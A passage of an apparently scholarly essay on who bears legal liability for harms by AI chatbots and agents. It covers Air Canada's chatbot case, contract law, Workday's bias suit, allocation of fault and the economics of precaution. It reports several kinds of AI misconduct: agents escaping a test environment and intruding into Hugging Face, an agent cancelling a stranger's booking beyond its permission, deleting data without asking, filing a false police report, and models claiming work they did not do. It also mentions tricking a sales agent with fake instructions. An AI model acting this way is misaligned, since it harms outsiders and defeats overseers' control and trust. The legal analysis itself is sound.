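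Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. It did not explain why. The argument would be surprising even for human staff, since firms are generally responsible for what employees tell customers on the job. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline responsible for everything on the site.

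Rivers then found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, a claim that customers would struggle to bring against an agent's vendor. The claim was easier to bring against the airline because it was telling its own customer how its fares worked. Rivers also saw no reason customers should have to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal member found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, although the airline had not told him what kind of system it was. The wrong answer and the lack of any evidence of precautions seem to have been enough for that finding. A deployer might do better if it can show that it tested its chatbot, or if it has suitable contract terms. Air Canada said its terms protected it but never supplied a copy of them.

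Moffatt won C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. The decision does not bind any court. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and there was no oral hearing. In an email to other law academics headed *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases. Barry Sookman, in his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), sees the ruling as a small step beyond earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

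Later law has supported the basic result but also complicated it. Since January 2026, a California statute, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. The claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers that used the software. Workday can be a legal agent because it is a company. The theory could make a vendor liable alongside its customers.

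### Contracts that nobody reviewed

Most American states have long recognized that software can make a contract. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law from 1999, is in force in every state except New York, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA calls a program that acts without human review an "electronic agent" but treats it as a tool. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14*, which enacts one of UETA's rules, two such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. In New York, a state statute and a federal one have much the same effect.

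UETA's drafters had simple programs in mind, such as one that reorders stock when it runs low. They foresaw that later programs might act autonomously and left it to courts to adapt. Proskauer expects the user to be responsible by default, but notes that under UETA a firm's intention is found in the "programming and use" of the machine. The developer of an AI agent does most of the programming, even though the deployer is the one using it.

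Section 10 of UETA deals with errors in electronic messages between the parties:

- If the parties agreed on a procedure for catching errors, and only one of them followed it, that party can cancel the effect of an error the other would have caught by following it too.
- A person who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's electronic agent can undo it if the agent gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The person has to report it promptly, return anything received and not have benefited from it.
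- In all other cases, the ordinary law of mistake and any contract between the parties apply.

The second rule, which businesses cannot contract out of, gives them a reason to add a confirmation screen. But it protects only people who make mistakes when dealing with a machine. A business whose own agent makes the mistake has to rely on an agreed procedure or the law of mistake.

Countries can also enact a model law on automated contracting that UNCITRAL, the United Nations' trade law commission, adopted in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes a system's action to whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. An optional article stops the other side from relying on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its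 guide that the model law does not affect any claim the user may have against the system's provider.

### An order for 10,000 lamps

Proskauer imagines an agent that is asked for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food and orders 101 two-packs. Suppose a retailer's purchasing agent makes a similar mistake and orders 10,000 lamps at $20 each when the retailer wanted 1,000.

| What happened | Can the buyer cancel under UETA? |
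|---|---|
| The supplier had agreed to query any order above 5,000 and did not | Yes, if the retailer followed the agreed procedure |
| The retailer's earlier orders were all close to 1,000, and a salesperson saw this one | Probably, because the supplier had reason to suspect a mistake |
| Earlier orders ranged from 500 to 12,000 | Probably not |
| A sole trader, not an agent, typed the extra zero on the supplier's automated site, which had no review step | Yes, after reporting it promptly and returning any lamps unused |

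The case in the second row is harder to decide if the supplier's side is automated too and nobody saw the order. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court had to decide whether a mistake could undo cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. The court considered what the winning side's programmer had known when writing the code, and it let the trades stand. Under American law, what the supplier had reason to know also matters, so a supplier that accepts huge orders without checking them might do worse there.

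UNCITRAL's optional article would usually lead to the same results for the agent's order, but it could discourage retailers from learning about their agents' faults. If the vendor had published figures showing that its agent often gets quantities wrong, the supplier could argue that the retailer should have expected the error. A retailer that knew more about these faults could then find it harder to escape the order.

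### A discount nobody authorized

Suppose a furniture shop lets an agent negotiate prices on its website, with instructions never to discount by more than 10%. The agent sells a $2,000 sofa for $1,200, $600 below the lowest authorized price. It had no actual authority to offer that price, but the shop had put it there to discuss prices, and 40% off is a believable sale. The customer can probably hold the shop to the deal under either the tool approach or apparent authority.

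The customer would probably lose if the price had been $20, or if she had tricked the agent with fake instructions from the manager, because she could not reasonably have believed that the shop agreed. A clear notice beside the chat window saying that staff must approve discounts above 10% would also help the shop. If its staff noticed the low price and delivered the sofa anyway, the shop would probably have ratified the sale.

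Private instructions to an agent therefore do little to protect a deployer from customers who never see them. The shop needs its checkout system to reject the price even if the agent has agreed to it.

### The fitness-class waiting list

In August 2026, an Australian known only as Andrew told ABC News that his personal agent had found a way around his gym's limits on advance bookings. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, reportedly with Anthropic's Claude. According to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*, Andrew then asked whether the agent could move him up a waiting list. The agent cancelled the top customer's place, which moved Andrew from fourth to third, and could not restore it. The booking software had not checked who was allowed to cancel a reservation.

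Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that the agent removed someone from the class, but the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, confirms only that it removed someone from a waiting list in its summary of the ABC report. The story comes largely from Andrew himself, and some readers doubted it because he works for a company that sells AI products.

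Rules on electronic contracts do little for the person who lost the place, because Andrew had no contract with them. Even if the cancellation counts as Andrew's act, that person would need to show that Andrew was careless, and losing a place in a queue is at most a small economic loss. If a concierge firm had been making the booking and one of its employees had cancelled the place, a court might well have held the firm vicariously liable, since the employee was doing the assigned job by improper means. If the firm had used an AI agent, the person who lost the place might first have to prove that the firm itself was careless.

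The gym might have a better claim than the customer, because Andrew's permission to use his account did not entitle the agent to break the gym's rules. In March 2026, a federal court in California applied similar reasoning in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, the vendor of Comet, an agent that shopped on Amazon through users' accounts. The court temporarily blocked Comet because it had the users' permission but not Amazon's. By June the case was before an appeals court.

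### Paying first and claiming later

Under these rules, the deployer usually pays first and then tries to recover the money from its vendor. If the retailer has to keep the lamps and resells the 9,000 extra ones for $15 each, it loses $45,000. If it pays the vendor $500 a month and the vendor's liability is capped at a year's fees, it can recover at most $6,000, and only if it can show that the vendor broke a promise or was otherwise at fault.

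There is a good case for leaving much of this loss with the deployer, which chose the task and its limits. The retailer knew it never needed more than 2,000 lamps at once and could have required a person to approve larger orders. A vendor that serves both corner shops and supermarkets cannot easily tell which orders are mistakes. Customers also benefit from having one obvious business to claim against, without having to find out who trained the model.

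That case is weaker for mistakes that ordinary limits do not catch. An airline can test its chatbot and restrict it to quoting published rules, but it usually cannot retrain the underlying model to stop inventing them. Anat Lior, a law professor quoted by Axios, thinks the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that firms should bear a share when their choices in deploying a model contribute to the harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

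Deployers may also have too little incentive to prevent mistakes, because few customers will pursue a small claim. If an airline's chatbot misled 100 passengers the way Moffatt was misled, their losses would total about C$65,000. If only five of them claimed, the airline would pay about C$3,250 in damages and might never contact the vendor.

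## Claims by outsiders against the developer

An outsider never accepted the developer's terms, so the liability cap does not limit what she can recover. In the lecture-notes example, a $120 cap kept the vendor's payouts to $0.12 per user, too little to justify a $1 safeguard. If the deleted files belonged to outsiders who could recover in full, the vendor would owe $15 per user on average. Even if only one in ten sued and won, it would owe $1.50 per user, enough to justify the safeguard.

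Two things weaken this incentive. The bar on claims for purely financial loss defeats many outsiders' tort claims, however careless the vendor was. And a vendor that loses to an outsider may be able to recover the money from its customer under an indemnity. But an indemnity is worth only what the customer can pay, so a vendor with many small customers still risks bearing some of the losses itself.

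Some outsiders avoid the first obstacle by suing under a statute that does not require physical harm.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells employers software for screening job applicants. Derek Mobley, an applicant rather than a customer, sued the company in 2023, claiming that the software had discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026).

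Federal discrimination laws cover employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin accepted that Workday could be an agent in this sense, because employers had allegedly handed it part of the traditional work of rejecting applicants. She contrasted Workday with the makers of spreadsheets and email programs, which take no part in choosing whom to hire. On that reasoning, a vendor's risk of liability grows as its software takes over more of a job, which is a problem for companies that advertise AI agents as replacements for staff.

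In May 2025 Lin provisionally approved a group claim against Workday for age discrimination, and more than 15,000 people have joined it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). In June 2026 a ruling kept claims under California law in the case because Workday has its headquarters in the state, as Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports. The applicants now want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability, which could include millions of people.

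On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to refuse to certify those classes and to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court could only judge job by job whether Workday had acted as an agent. It also says there is no evidence that its AI features scored or screened most of the people who joined. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

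Workday also points out that applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected whether or not the software is biased. But the high rejection rate also makes it hard for any individual to prove her case. Suppose biased screening raised the rejection rate for older applicants from 95% to 97%. Of every 97 people rejected, 95 would have been rejected anyway, so the chance that any one of them was rejected because of the bias is only about 2%.

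Statistics for the whole group could reveal those two extra rejections even if no applicant could show that hers was one of them. According to Workday, however, the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the two sides exchanged did not include it. If Lin breaks up the group, Workday will face only the applicants who can afford to sue alone, so it will have less reason to look for bias in its product.

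The agency theory also depends on the discrimination statutes. A supplier who goes unpaid because an AI agent matched the wrong invoice has no similar law to use against the vendor.

### The suits over the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models left a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face says the agents accessed five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

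Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit law group, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST argues that the agents knowingly entered Hugging Face's computers without permission, and that OpenAI's staff caused this knowingly or by wilful blindness. LASST claims this breached California's laws on computer access and fraud. It also argues that leaving other people to bear the harm from unsafe decisions is an unfair business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. A court may be reluctant to find that software "knowingly" did anything, so the first claim probably depends on what OpenAI's staff knew.

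The agents did not hack LASST, and its claimed injury is the work and resources it diverted to responding to the incident. A private claimant under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court accepted an organisation's diverted staff time as such a loss. Private claimants cannot win damages under the law, and LASST asks only for an injunction against unauthorized access and unfair practices. OpenAI did not immediately respond to questions about the suit, according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

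California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a broader case on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, tested them without the safeguards it puts in public releases, and missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. He also alleges that OpenAI deceived the public by assuring it that such tests were run under strict control. By his account, OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but has publicly disclosed only 27.

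Bonta relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. Neither claim requires him to show that the state lost money. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, pay restitution, and give up any profits from those practices. He also wants a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC.

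The size of that penalty depends almost entirely on what counts as a violation. The total would be $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI, if the court counted 80 incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million people who had read a misleading assurance about safety. California courts have discretion over the count. In 2022 an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh. The trial judge in that case had counted individual marketing communications.

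OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He also described steps OpenAI has taken since July, including publishing technical reports and strengthening safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Common practice is not a complete defence even in a negligence case. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugs that lacked working radios, Judge Learned Hand held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

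Other developers face a similar claim. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups seek an injunction against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups cite several incidents involving outsiders, including one in which an AI agent sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

California's suit could cost OpenAI a great deal without Hugging Face receiving anything, because penalties go to the government and restitution returns only what a defendant wrongly obtained. Developers would still have a reason to take care, since a penalty deters as well as damages of the same size.

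But the suits over Hugging Face are a poor guide to cases where a customer's agent does the damage. OpenAI was testing its own agents, so no customer had chosen the task or left a powerful key in a file. A vendor sued over a customer's agent could blame the customer for both the task and the key. The deception claim is the most likely to apply to such a vendor, because the Unfair Competition Law also covers advertising guardrails that do not work.

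Anthropic has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open legal question (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*). Companies disclose such risks to investors partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how much Anthropic expects to pay.

### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It expressly preserves every other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

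If a rental firm sued Anysphere in California over the PocketOS deletion, Anysphere could therefore still argue that:

- Railway caused most of the loss by storing the backups in the volume they were meant to protect
- nobody could have foreseen that the agent would search unrelated files for a key
- Crane was at fault for leaving the key there, and PocketOS for keeping no recent copy elsewhere
- the firm's loss was purely financial, so Anysphere owed it no duty of care

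The statute prohibits defendants from arguing that the agent acted on its own, but they may still be able to argue that they could not have predicted what it would do. A lawyer could support both arguments with the same facts, so the statute restricts defendants less than its wording suggests. The prohibited argument was never strong before a judge, as Air Canada found when it tried something similar, though a jury might have been more receptive.

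### How courts divide the fault

When several parties are to blame for one loss, American states use different rules for what each pays. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) illustrate the main rules with a loss of $100,000. Suppose an agent deletes an outsider's records. A jury assigns 20% of the fault to the outsider for keeping no backup, 50% to the deployer, which is bankrupt, and 30% to the agent vendor.

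| Rule | What the vendor pays |
|---|---|
| Proportionate liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $30,000 |
| Joint and several liability: the victim can collect everything she is owed from any defendant at fault | $80,000 |
| Joint and several liability only for a defendant with at least 51% of the fault | $30,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a victim with any fault recovers nothing | $0 |

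The first three rows assume comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's compensation by her own share of the fault. In many states, a victim whose share reaches a cut-off of 50% or 51% recovers nothing.

California applies joint and several liability to financial losses but not to pain and suffering, so a vendor with 1% of the fault could owe the whole $80,000. English law and the new European directive also let a victim collect the full amount from any one of the parties liable for the same damage.

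A defendant that pays more than its share can usually claim the excess from the others. If the deployer in the example were solvent, the vendor could recover $50,000 from it and end up paying $30,000 under either of the first two rules. Joint and several liability therefore gives the vendor no extra reason to take care unless the deployer is insolvent. It also gives the vendor a reason to avoid customers who could not pay, or to require them to carry insurance.

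Replacing an employee with an AI agent can change whether the employer is jointly and severally liable. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% crossed the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A jury cannot assign a share of the fault to an AI agent, so the result depends on where it puts the blame that a human employee would have received.

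Colorado's SB 26-189, passed in 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and replaces the state's earlier AI Act. As Nguyen and colleagues explain, it covers claims under state discrimination law over important decisions that automated systems materially influenced, and it divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It does not help someone whose data an agent deletes. If a rejected applicant won $50,000 and the vendor had 30% of the fault, the vendor would owe $15,000. This protects vendors from paying for an employer's misuse of their software, but leaves the applicant short if the employer cannot pay. The rule also seems to assume that a developer can be at fault for such a decision, which Workday is still disputing in California.

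### How mock jurors assigned the blame

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whom jurors blame when they cannot blame the AI. They recruited 199 college-educated Americans online and gave each two of four invented cases. The participants first divided the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company behind it and the AI itself. They then learned that an AI system is not a legal person, and divided the fault again without it. In the last round they learned some of the rules for dividing liability, while a calculator showed what their percentages would mean in dollars.

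One case closely resembles the PocketOS deletion, except that the victim is an outsider. An electronics shop and a restaurant share a server, which the shop's owner manages. He has ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels. The restaurant's owner gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The agent finds the server full, assumes that order data more than a week old no longer matters, and deletes it without asking. Most of the data belongs to the shop, which loses $100,000.

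Thirty-six percent of the participants gave the AI some of the fault in at least one of their two cases. In the data-loss case, 37% of the answers did. One participant gave the agent 65% of the fault because it had deleted business data without checking, and gave the company no separate blame because the company wasn't directly involved. Section 1714.46 is meant to keep this confusion out of court, but the participant blamed the agent instead of the company without a defence lawyer suggesting it.

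When participants could no longer blame the AI, they moved some of its share to the victim or the user in 73% of the answers that had blamed it. This figure exaggerates the problem because it includes every answer in which the company didn't absorb the AI's whole share. For example, one participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, then changed the first three to 12%, 47% and 41%. This answer counts towards the 73% even though it only scales up the other shares in proportion. In 27% of the answers, participants moved more blame to the victim or the user than proportional scaling would. This is better evidence of a bias, but it isn't a net figure, because other participants moved extra blame to the company.

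Participants gave the shop's owner 41% of the fault on average, which would cut his compensation to about $59,000. In 17 of the 51 answers in one group, his share was between 50% and 70%, which would leave him with nothing in a state that bars compensation at 50% fault. So an outsider who never agreed to a vendor's terms can still lose much of his claim for failing to keep a backup.

Learning the legal rules changed few answers. Of 258 answers from people who had learned a rule with a cut-off, 10 crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered the shop owner's share from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to be paid, and repeated the earlier reasons almost word for word. Across all the cases, learning such a rule raised the chance of an outcome on the victim's side of the cut-off by 3.9 percentage points (uncertainty range 0.3 to 7.6).

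Nguyen and colleagues conclude that joint and several liability should apply to anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. That would help when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who cannot pay, but not in the 24% of answers that blamed the AI where the extra blame went only to the victim.

The percentages are at best a rough guide to what a real jury would decide, because the participants did not deliberate or hear from lawyers, and the researchers wrote the cases to put the fault close to the legal cut-offs. The shop owner's claim might not reach a jury, because a judge who did not regard his data as property could dismiss it as a claim for purely financial loss.

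## The least-cost avoider: who can prevent an agent's error most cheaply

The mock jurors divided losses according to blame. Economists who study accident law usually ask instead which party could have prevented a loss most cheaply, and they call that party the least-cost avoider. The case for shifting liability depends on the claim that developers could prevent many agent errors at lower cost than anyone else.

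### Calabresi, Hirschoff and Coase

Guido Calabresi made the least-cost avoider central to tort theory in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls it the most important book on the subject in fifty years. Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the sum of accident losses and the costs of avoiding them. On that view, spending $100 to prevent a $60 loss is a mistake, whoever is to blame for the loss.

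*Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Hirschoff and Calabresi, 1972) turned this into a rule for courts. Under the Hand formula, a judge weighs the cost of a precaution against the risk. Under the paper's test, the judge asks only which party was better placed to weigh the two and act on the answer, and leaves the loss with that party. A court would decide whether the vendor or the deployer was better placed to find out what a confirmation step costs and act on it, without needing to know the cost itself.

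Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that if the parties can bargain cheaply, the choice of who is liable may not affect which precautions are taken. The online essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* explains this with a steam train whose sparks set fire to crops. Suppose the cheapest precaution is for the farmer to plant clover, which burns less easily. The farmer will plant clover whether or not the railway is liable for fires, but the railway will pay for it if it is liable, and the farmer will pay if it isn't.

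Herbosch doubts that this works for AI agents. Experiments have given the theory limited support, and parties find it hard to bargain over behaviour that neither can predict. A firm that accepts a vendor's terms with one click does not bargain, and outsiders have no chance to do so.

### A million actions a month

Suppose a vendor's customers run a million actions a month through its agent. One in 200 goes wrong, at an average cost of $200, so the 5,000 errors cost $1,000,000. The customers can check every action for 40 cents, or $400,000 in total. The checks catch 80% of the errors, which leaves $200,000 of losses and brings the total cost to $600,000.

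Now suppose the vendor spends $100,000 a month on calibration, and the agent learns to flag the 20% of actions most likely to be wrong, which contain 80% of the errors. Checking only the flagged actions costs $80,000 and catches 3,200 errors. The remaining 1,800 cost $360,000, so the total, including calibration, is $540,000. This arrangement is cheaper even though it lets 800 more errors through.

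Calibration cuts the deployers' costs from $600,000 to $440,000 but costs the vendor $100,000. A vendor that is not liable for errors therefore gains nothing from calibration unless it can charge for it. Deployers would pay up to $160,000, so both sides could gain from a deal, provided the deployers can tell good flags from bad ones.

Making the vendor pay for every loss brings the total back up to $1,000,000, the worst result in this example. Deployers who expect full compensation have no reason to spend 40 cents on a check. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when somebody else bears the loss. The vendor then has no reason to calibrate either, because a flag prevents nothing if nobody looks at it.

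The vendor could try to avoid this by paying deployers to check the flagged actions. But a deployer whose losses are covered could approve all 200,000 without checking them and keep the payment. If a second AI model could make the same checks at the same price, the vendor could run them itself, and the total would return to $540,000. Moral hazard is therefore most serious for checks that depend on the deployer's own knowledge, such as whether a retailer wanted 10,000 lamps.

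The saving also depends on how good the flags are. If the flagged actions contained less than 72.5% of the errors, calibration would cost more than it saved. The flags in the example have an AUROC of about 0.80. They are nearly as good as those from Mammen and colleagues' classifier on database tasks, and far better than those from the commercial models Kaddour and colleagues tested as reviewers.

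### Liability rules when both sides can take care

Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005) shows that the law can avoid this moral hazard in two ways. One is to make the injurer strictly liable but refuse compensation to victims who failed to take proper care. The other is negligence, under which an injurer who takes proper care owes nothing. Victims then bear the remaining losses, so they have a reason to be careful too. In Shavell's model, both rules lead both sides to take the right amount of care, as long as courts set the required standards correctly.

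| Rule | What the two sides do | Vendor's cost | Deployers' cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor never liable and cannot charge for flags | Deployers check everything | $0 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Vendor never liable but sells the flags for $130,000 | Vendor calibrates; deployers check flagged actions | $30,000 gain | $570,000 | $540,000 |
| Vendor liable for every loss | Neither takes care | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
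| Vendor liable only if it fails to calibrate | Vendor calibrates; deployers check flagged actions | $100,000 | $440,000 | $540,000 |
| Vendor liable for every loss, except to deployers who ignore flags | Vendor calibrates; deployers check flagged actions | $460,000 | $80,000 | $540,000 |

The $130,000 charge is the only change in the agent's price that the table includes. A vendor facing $360,000 in claims would try to add them to the price, so deployers could pay about the same under either of the last two rules.

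The last rule has a weakness. Shavell assumes that each side takes the other's care as given, but a vendor designs its agent first and can count on its customers to respond. Suppose courts expected deployers to check everything if the agent gave no flags. A vendor would then leave the work to its customers, because it would owe only $200,000 for the errors that got past their checks, compared with total costs of $460,000 if it calibrated the agent. To prevent this, courts would have to require no more checking from deployers than good flags would have left them to do. A vendor whose agent gave no flags would then face the full $1,000,000.

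Negligence has a different weakness, because it covers only care that a court can observe and assess. Shavell's example of care that is hard to observe is how often a driver checks the rear-view mirror. For an agent, the equivalent might be how the model developer grades final reports during training, which affects whether the model learns to claim work it hasn't done. An outsider would struggle to say what the right grading method was, or even to find out which method the developer used. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to improve its grading without anyone having to prove that it was bad. This is probably the best economic argument for strict liability, and it applies to the faults that customers can't fix.

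### How much people use the agent

Losses depend on how often people use an agent as well as on the care taken to prevent errors. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) gives the example of taxi drivers who all drive carefully. Under negligence they owe nothing to the pedestrians they still occasionally hit, so fares don't include the cost of those accidents and people take too many taxis. Strict liability would raise fares and reduce the number of rides.

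In the worked example, calibration and checking cost 18 cents per action, and the remaining errors cost 36 cents. If those errors hurt outsiders and neither the vendor nor the deployer was careless, nobody who decides whether to use the agent pays the 36 cents. A deployer would therefore still run an action worth 25 cents to it, even though the action's total cost is 54 cents.

When the losses fall on customers themselves, strict liability can cause overuse too. Shavell describes a man who has bought a power lawn mower and has no reason to mow less often, because he will be compensated for any accident. A customer who pays a flat monthly fee for an agent is in the same position. If the vendor charged for each action, it could include the expected loss in the price, and customers would be less likely to hand over tasks of little value.

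Shavell proves that when injurers and victims choose both how careful to be and how much of an activity to do, no liability rule based on their care and the harm can lead both sides to make the right choices. Each side would have to bear the whole loss to choose correctly, but compensation shifts the loss from the victim to the injurer. Both would bear it if injurers paid the state for the harm and victims bore their own losses. Civil penalties like those California wants from OpenAI could have this effect, but they would have to match the harm, and victims would get nothing.

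### Which precautions each side does best

| Precaution | Party best placed to take it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Flag the actions most likely to be wrong | Model developer or agent vendor | One improvement serves every customer, and only the model developer can change the training |
| Report accurately what the agent did | Model developer, with checks by the agent vendor | The fault may start in training, and the vendor usually holds the log |
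| Ask before irreversible actions by default | Agent vendor | It controls what happens between the model's decision and the command |
| Limit keys, permissions and spending | Deployer | It knows what the job requires |
| Keep a separate backup | Deployer | It knows which data it cannot afford to lose |
| Decide how much checking a task deserves | Deployer | It knows what an error would cost |

*Delegation Rights* (2026), which considers agents that act through people's accounts on other companies' platforms, divides responsibility along similar lines. The agent's provider would answer for actions outside the agent's permission, missing logs and misleading claims of compliance. Account holders would answer for fraudulent instructions and for knowingly overriding required warnings, and the platform for carelessness in its own basic security. The paper offers this division as a reasonable principle,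 not as a result derived from its economic model.

Calibration and knowledge of the stakes are worth much more together than separately. In the worked example, a 40-cent check that catches 80% of errors pays for itself when the expected loss from an action is above 50 cents. About 2% of flagged actions are wrong, so a deployer should check a flagged action if a mistake would cost more than $25. Only one in 800 unflagged actions is wrong, so the threshold for those is $400. The deployer should therefore check an unflagged $5,000 payment but not a flagged email that could do $10 of harm.

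Hirschoff and Calabresi's test is difficult to apply here because the vendor is better placed to learn how likely an error is, while the deployer knows what it would cost, and neither can weigh the precaution without the other's information. The vendor can usually tell the deployer the probability more easily than the deployer can explain the value of every file and payment. That suggests the deployer should make the final decision about checking, but only if the vendor has given it reliable figures.

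### The case for the developer

One argument for placing liability on the developer is that a designer can guard against user error once, while users would otherwise have to be careful every time, as a reader points out in a comment on *Principles for Product Liability with Application to AI*. In the earlier example, a confirmation prompt cost the vendor $200,000 a year. If 10,000 customers each spent four hours building their own safeguard, at $90 an hour, they would spend $3.6 million in total. The reader makes an exception for malicious users, who can simply choose to behave and who will look for ways around any safeguard.

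A single safeguard can also be wrong for many customers. Someone who deletes test files all day would lose a lot of time to confirmation requests, even at four seconds each. The vendor can mostly solve this problem by leaving the safeguard on by default and letting customers turn it off for particular tasks. A customer that turned it off everywhere would then have a weaker claim against the vendor.

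In *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, Sharkey (2024) urges courts to look for the "cheapest cost avoider" instead of arguing about whether AI is a product or a service. She relies on *Brookes v. Lyft*, in which a pedestrian hit by a Lyft driver claimed that Lyft's app was dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to answer its messages. The Florida court allowed the product liability claim, partly because Lyft was best placed to control the risks of its own app. Lyft could redesign the messages for every driver, although the driver in this case could have ignored them.

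Sharkey also discusses *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that others later added to its equipment. By analogy, a model developer might have to warn about dangers that arise only when an agent vendor connects the model to live systems. But the analogy is weaker if the vendor understands those systems better than the developer does.

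Her test doesn't always favour the customer. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Sharkey wants courts to ask whether "the interactive user or the A.I. developer" can best prevent the harm. She focuses mainly on physical injury and property damage, so her approach could help a company with a wrong invoice match only if courts relaxed their bar on claims for purely financial loss.

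Sharkey also argues that lawsuits bring out information. Drug companies continue to learn about side effects after a medicine goes on sale, and the threat of claims gives them a reason to test for these and warn patients. Liability might likewise push AI developers to keep measuring how their agents fail. Ramakrishnan warns in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that liability can instead discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks, because what they find may be used against them. Both effects are plausible. Drug companies have to report to a regulator, and without a similar duty AI developers have more freedom not to look.

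*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that deployers check too little because each pays the full cost of its own checks, while the resulting tools and safety knowledge benefit the whole economy. A vendor captures more of that benefit because it can use one customer's error to make a fix for all of them. It still does not capture the benefit to competitors that learn from its fixes, so moving liability to vendors would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

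### The case for the deployer

The deployer decides whether to use an agent at all, and for what. Herbosch considers a business that chooses an agent and then suffers a loss because the agent performs badly. If the business must bear the loss, it has a reason to judge how far to rely on the agent, and it can avoid much harm even with a poor agent. With good information, it could also choose the agent that best suits it. He therefore thinks the law should mainly require developers to provide accurate information in such cases, at least as a starting point.

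Herbosch goes further for highly complex systems and favours strict liability for their developers. A developer cannot fully explain the limits of a system whose behaviour it cannot fully predict, so the more complex the agent, the less a deployer can achieve by making an informed choice. Careless deployers would receive less compensation, and Herbosch would expect more care from a deployer as its understanding of the agent improved. This gives developers a reason to inform their customers well, because doing so shifts some of the responsibility to them.

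Another argument for the deployer is that it can limit the damage from errors that nobody predicted. An order limit or a separate backup works whatever caused the mistake. These precautions also protect against staff mistakes and hackers, so only part of their cost should be counted as the cost of guarding against the agent's errors.

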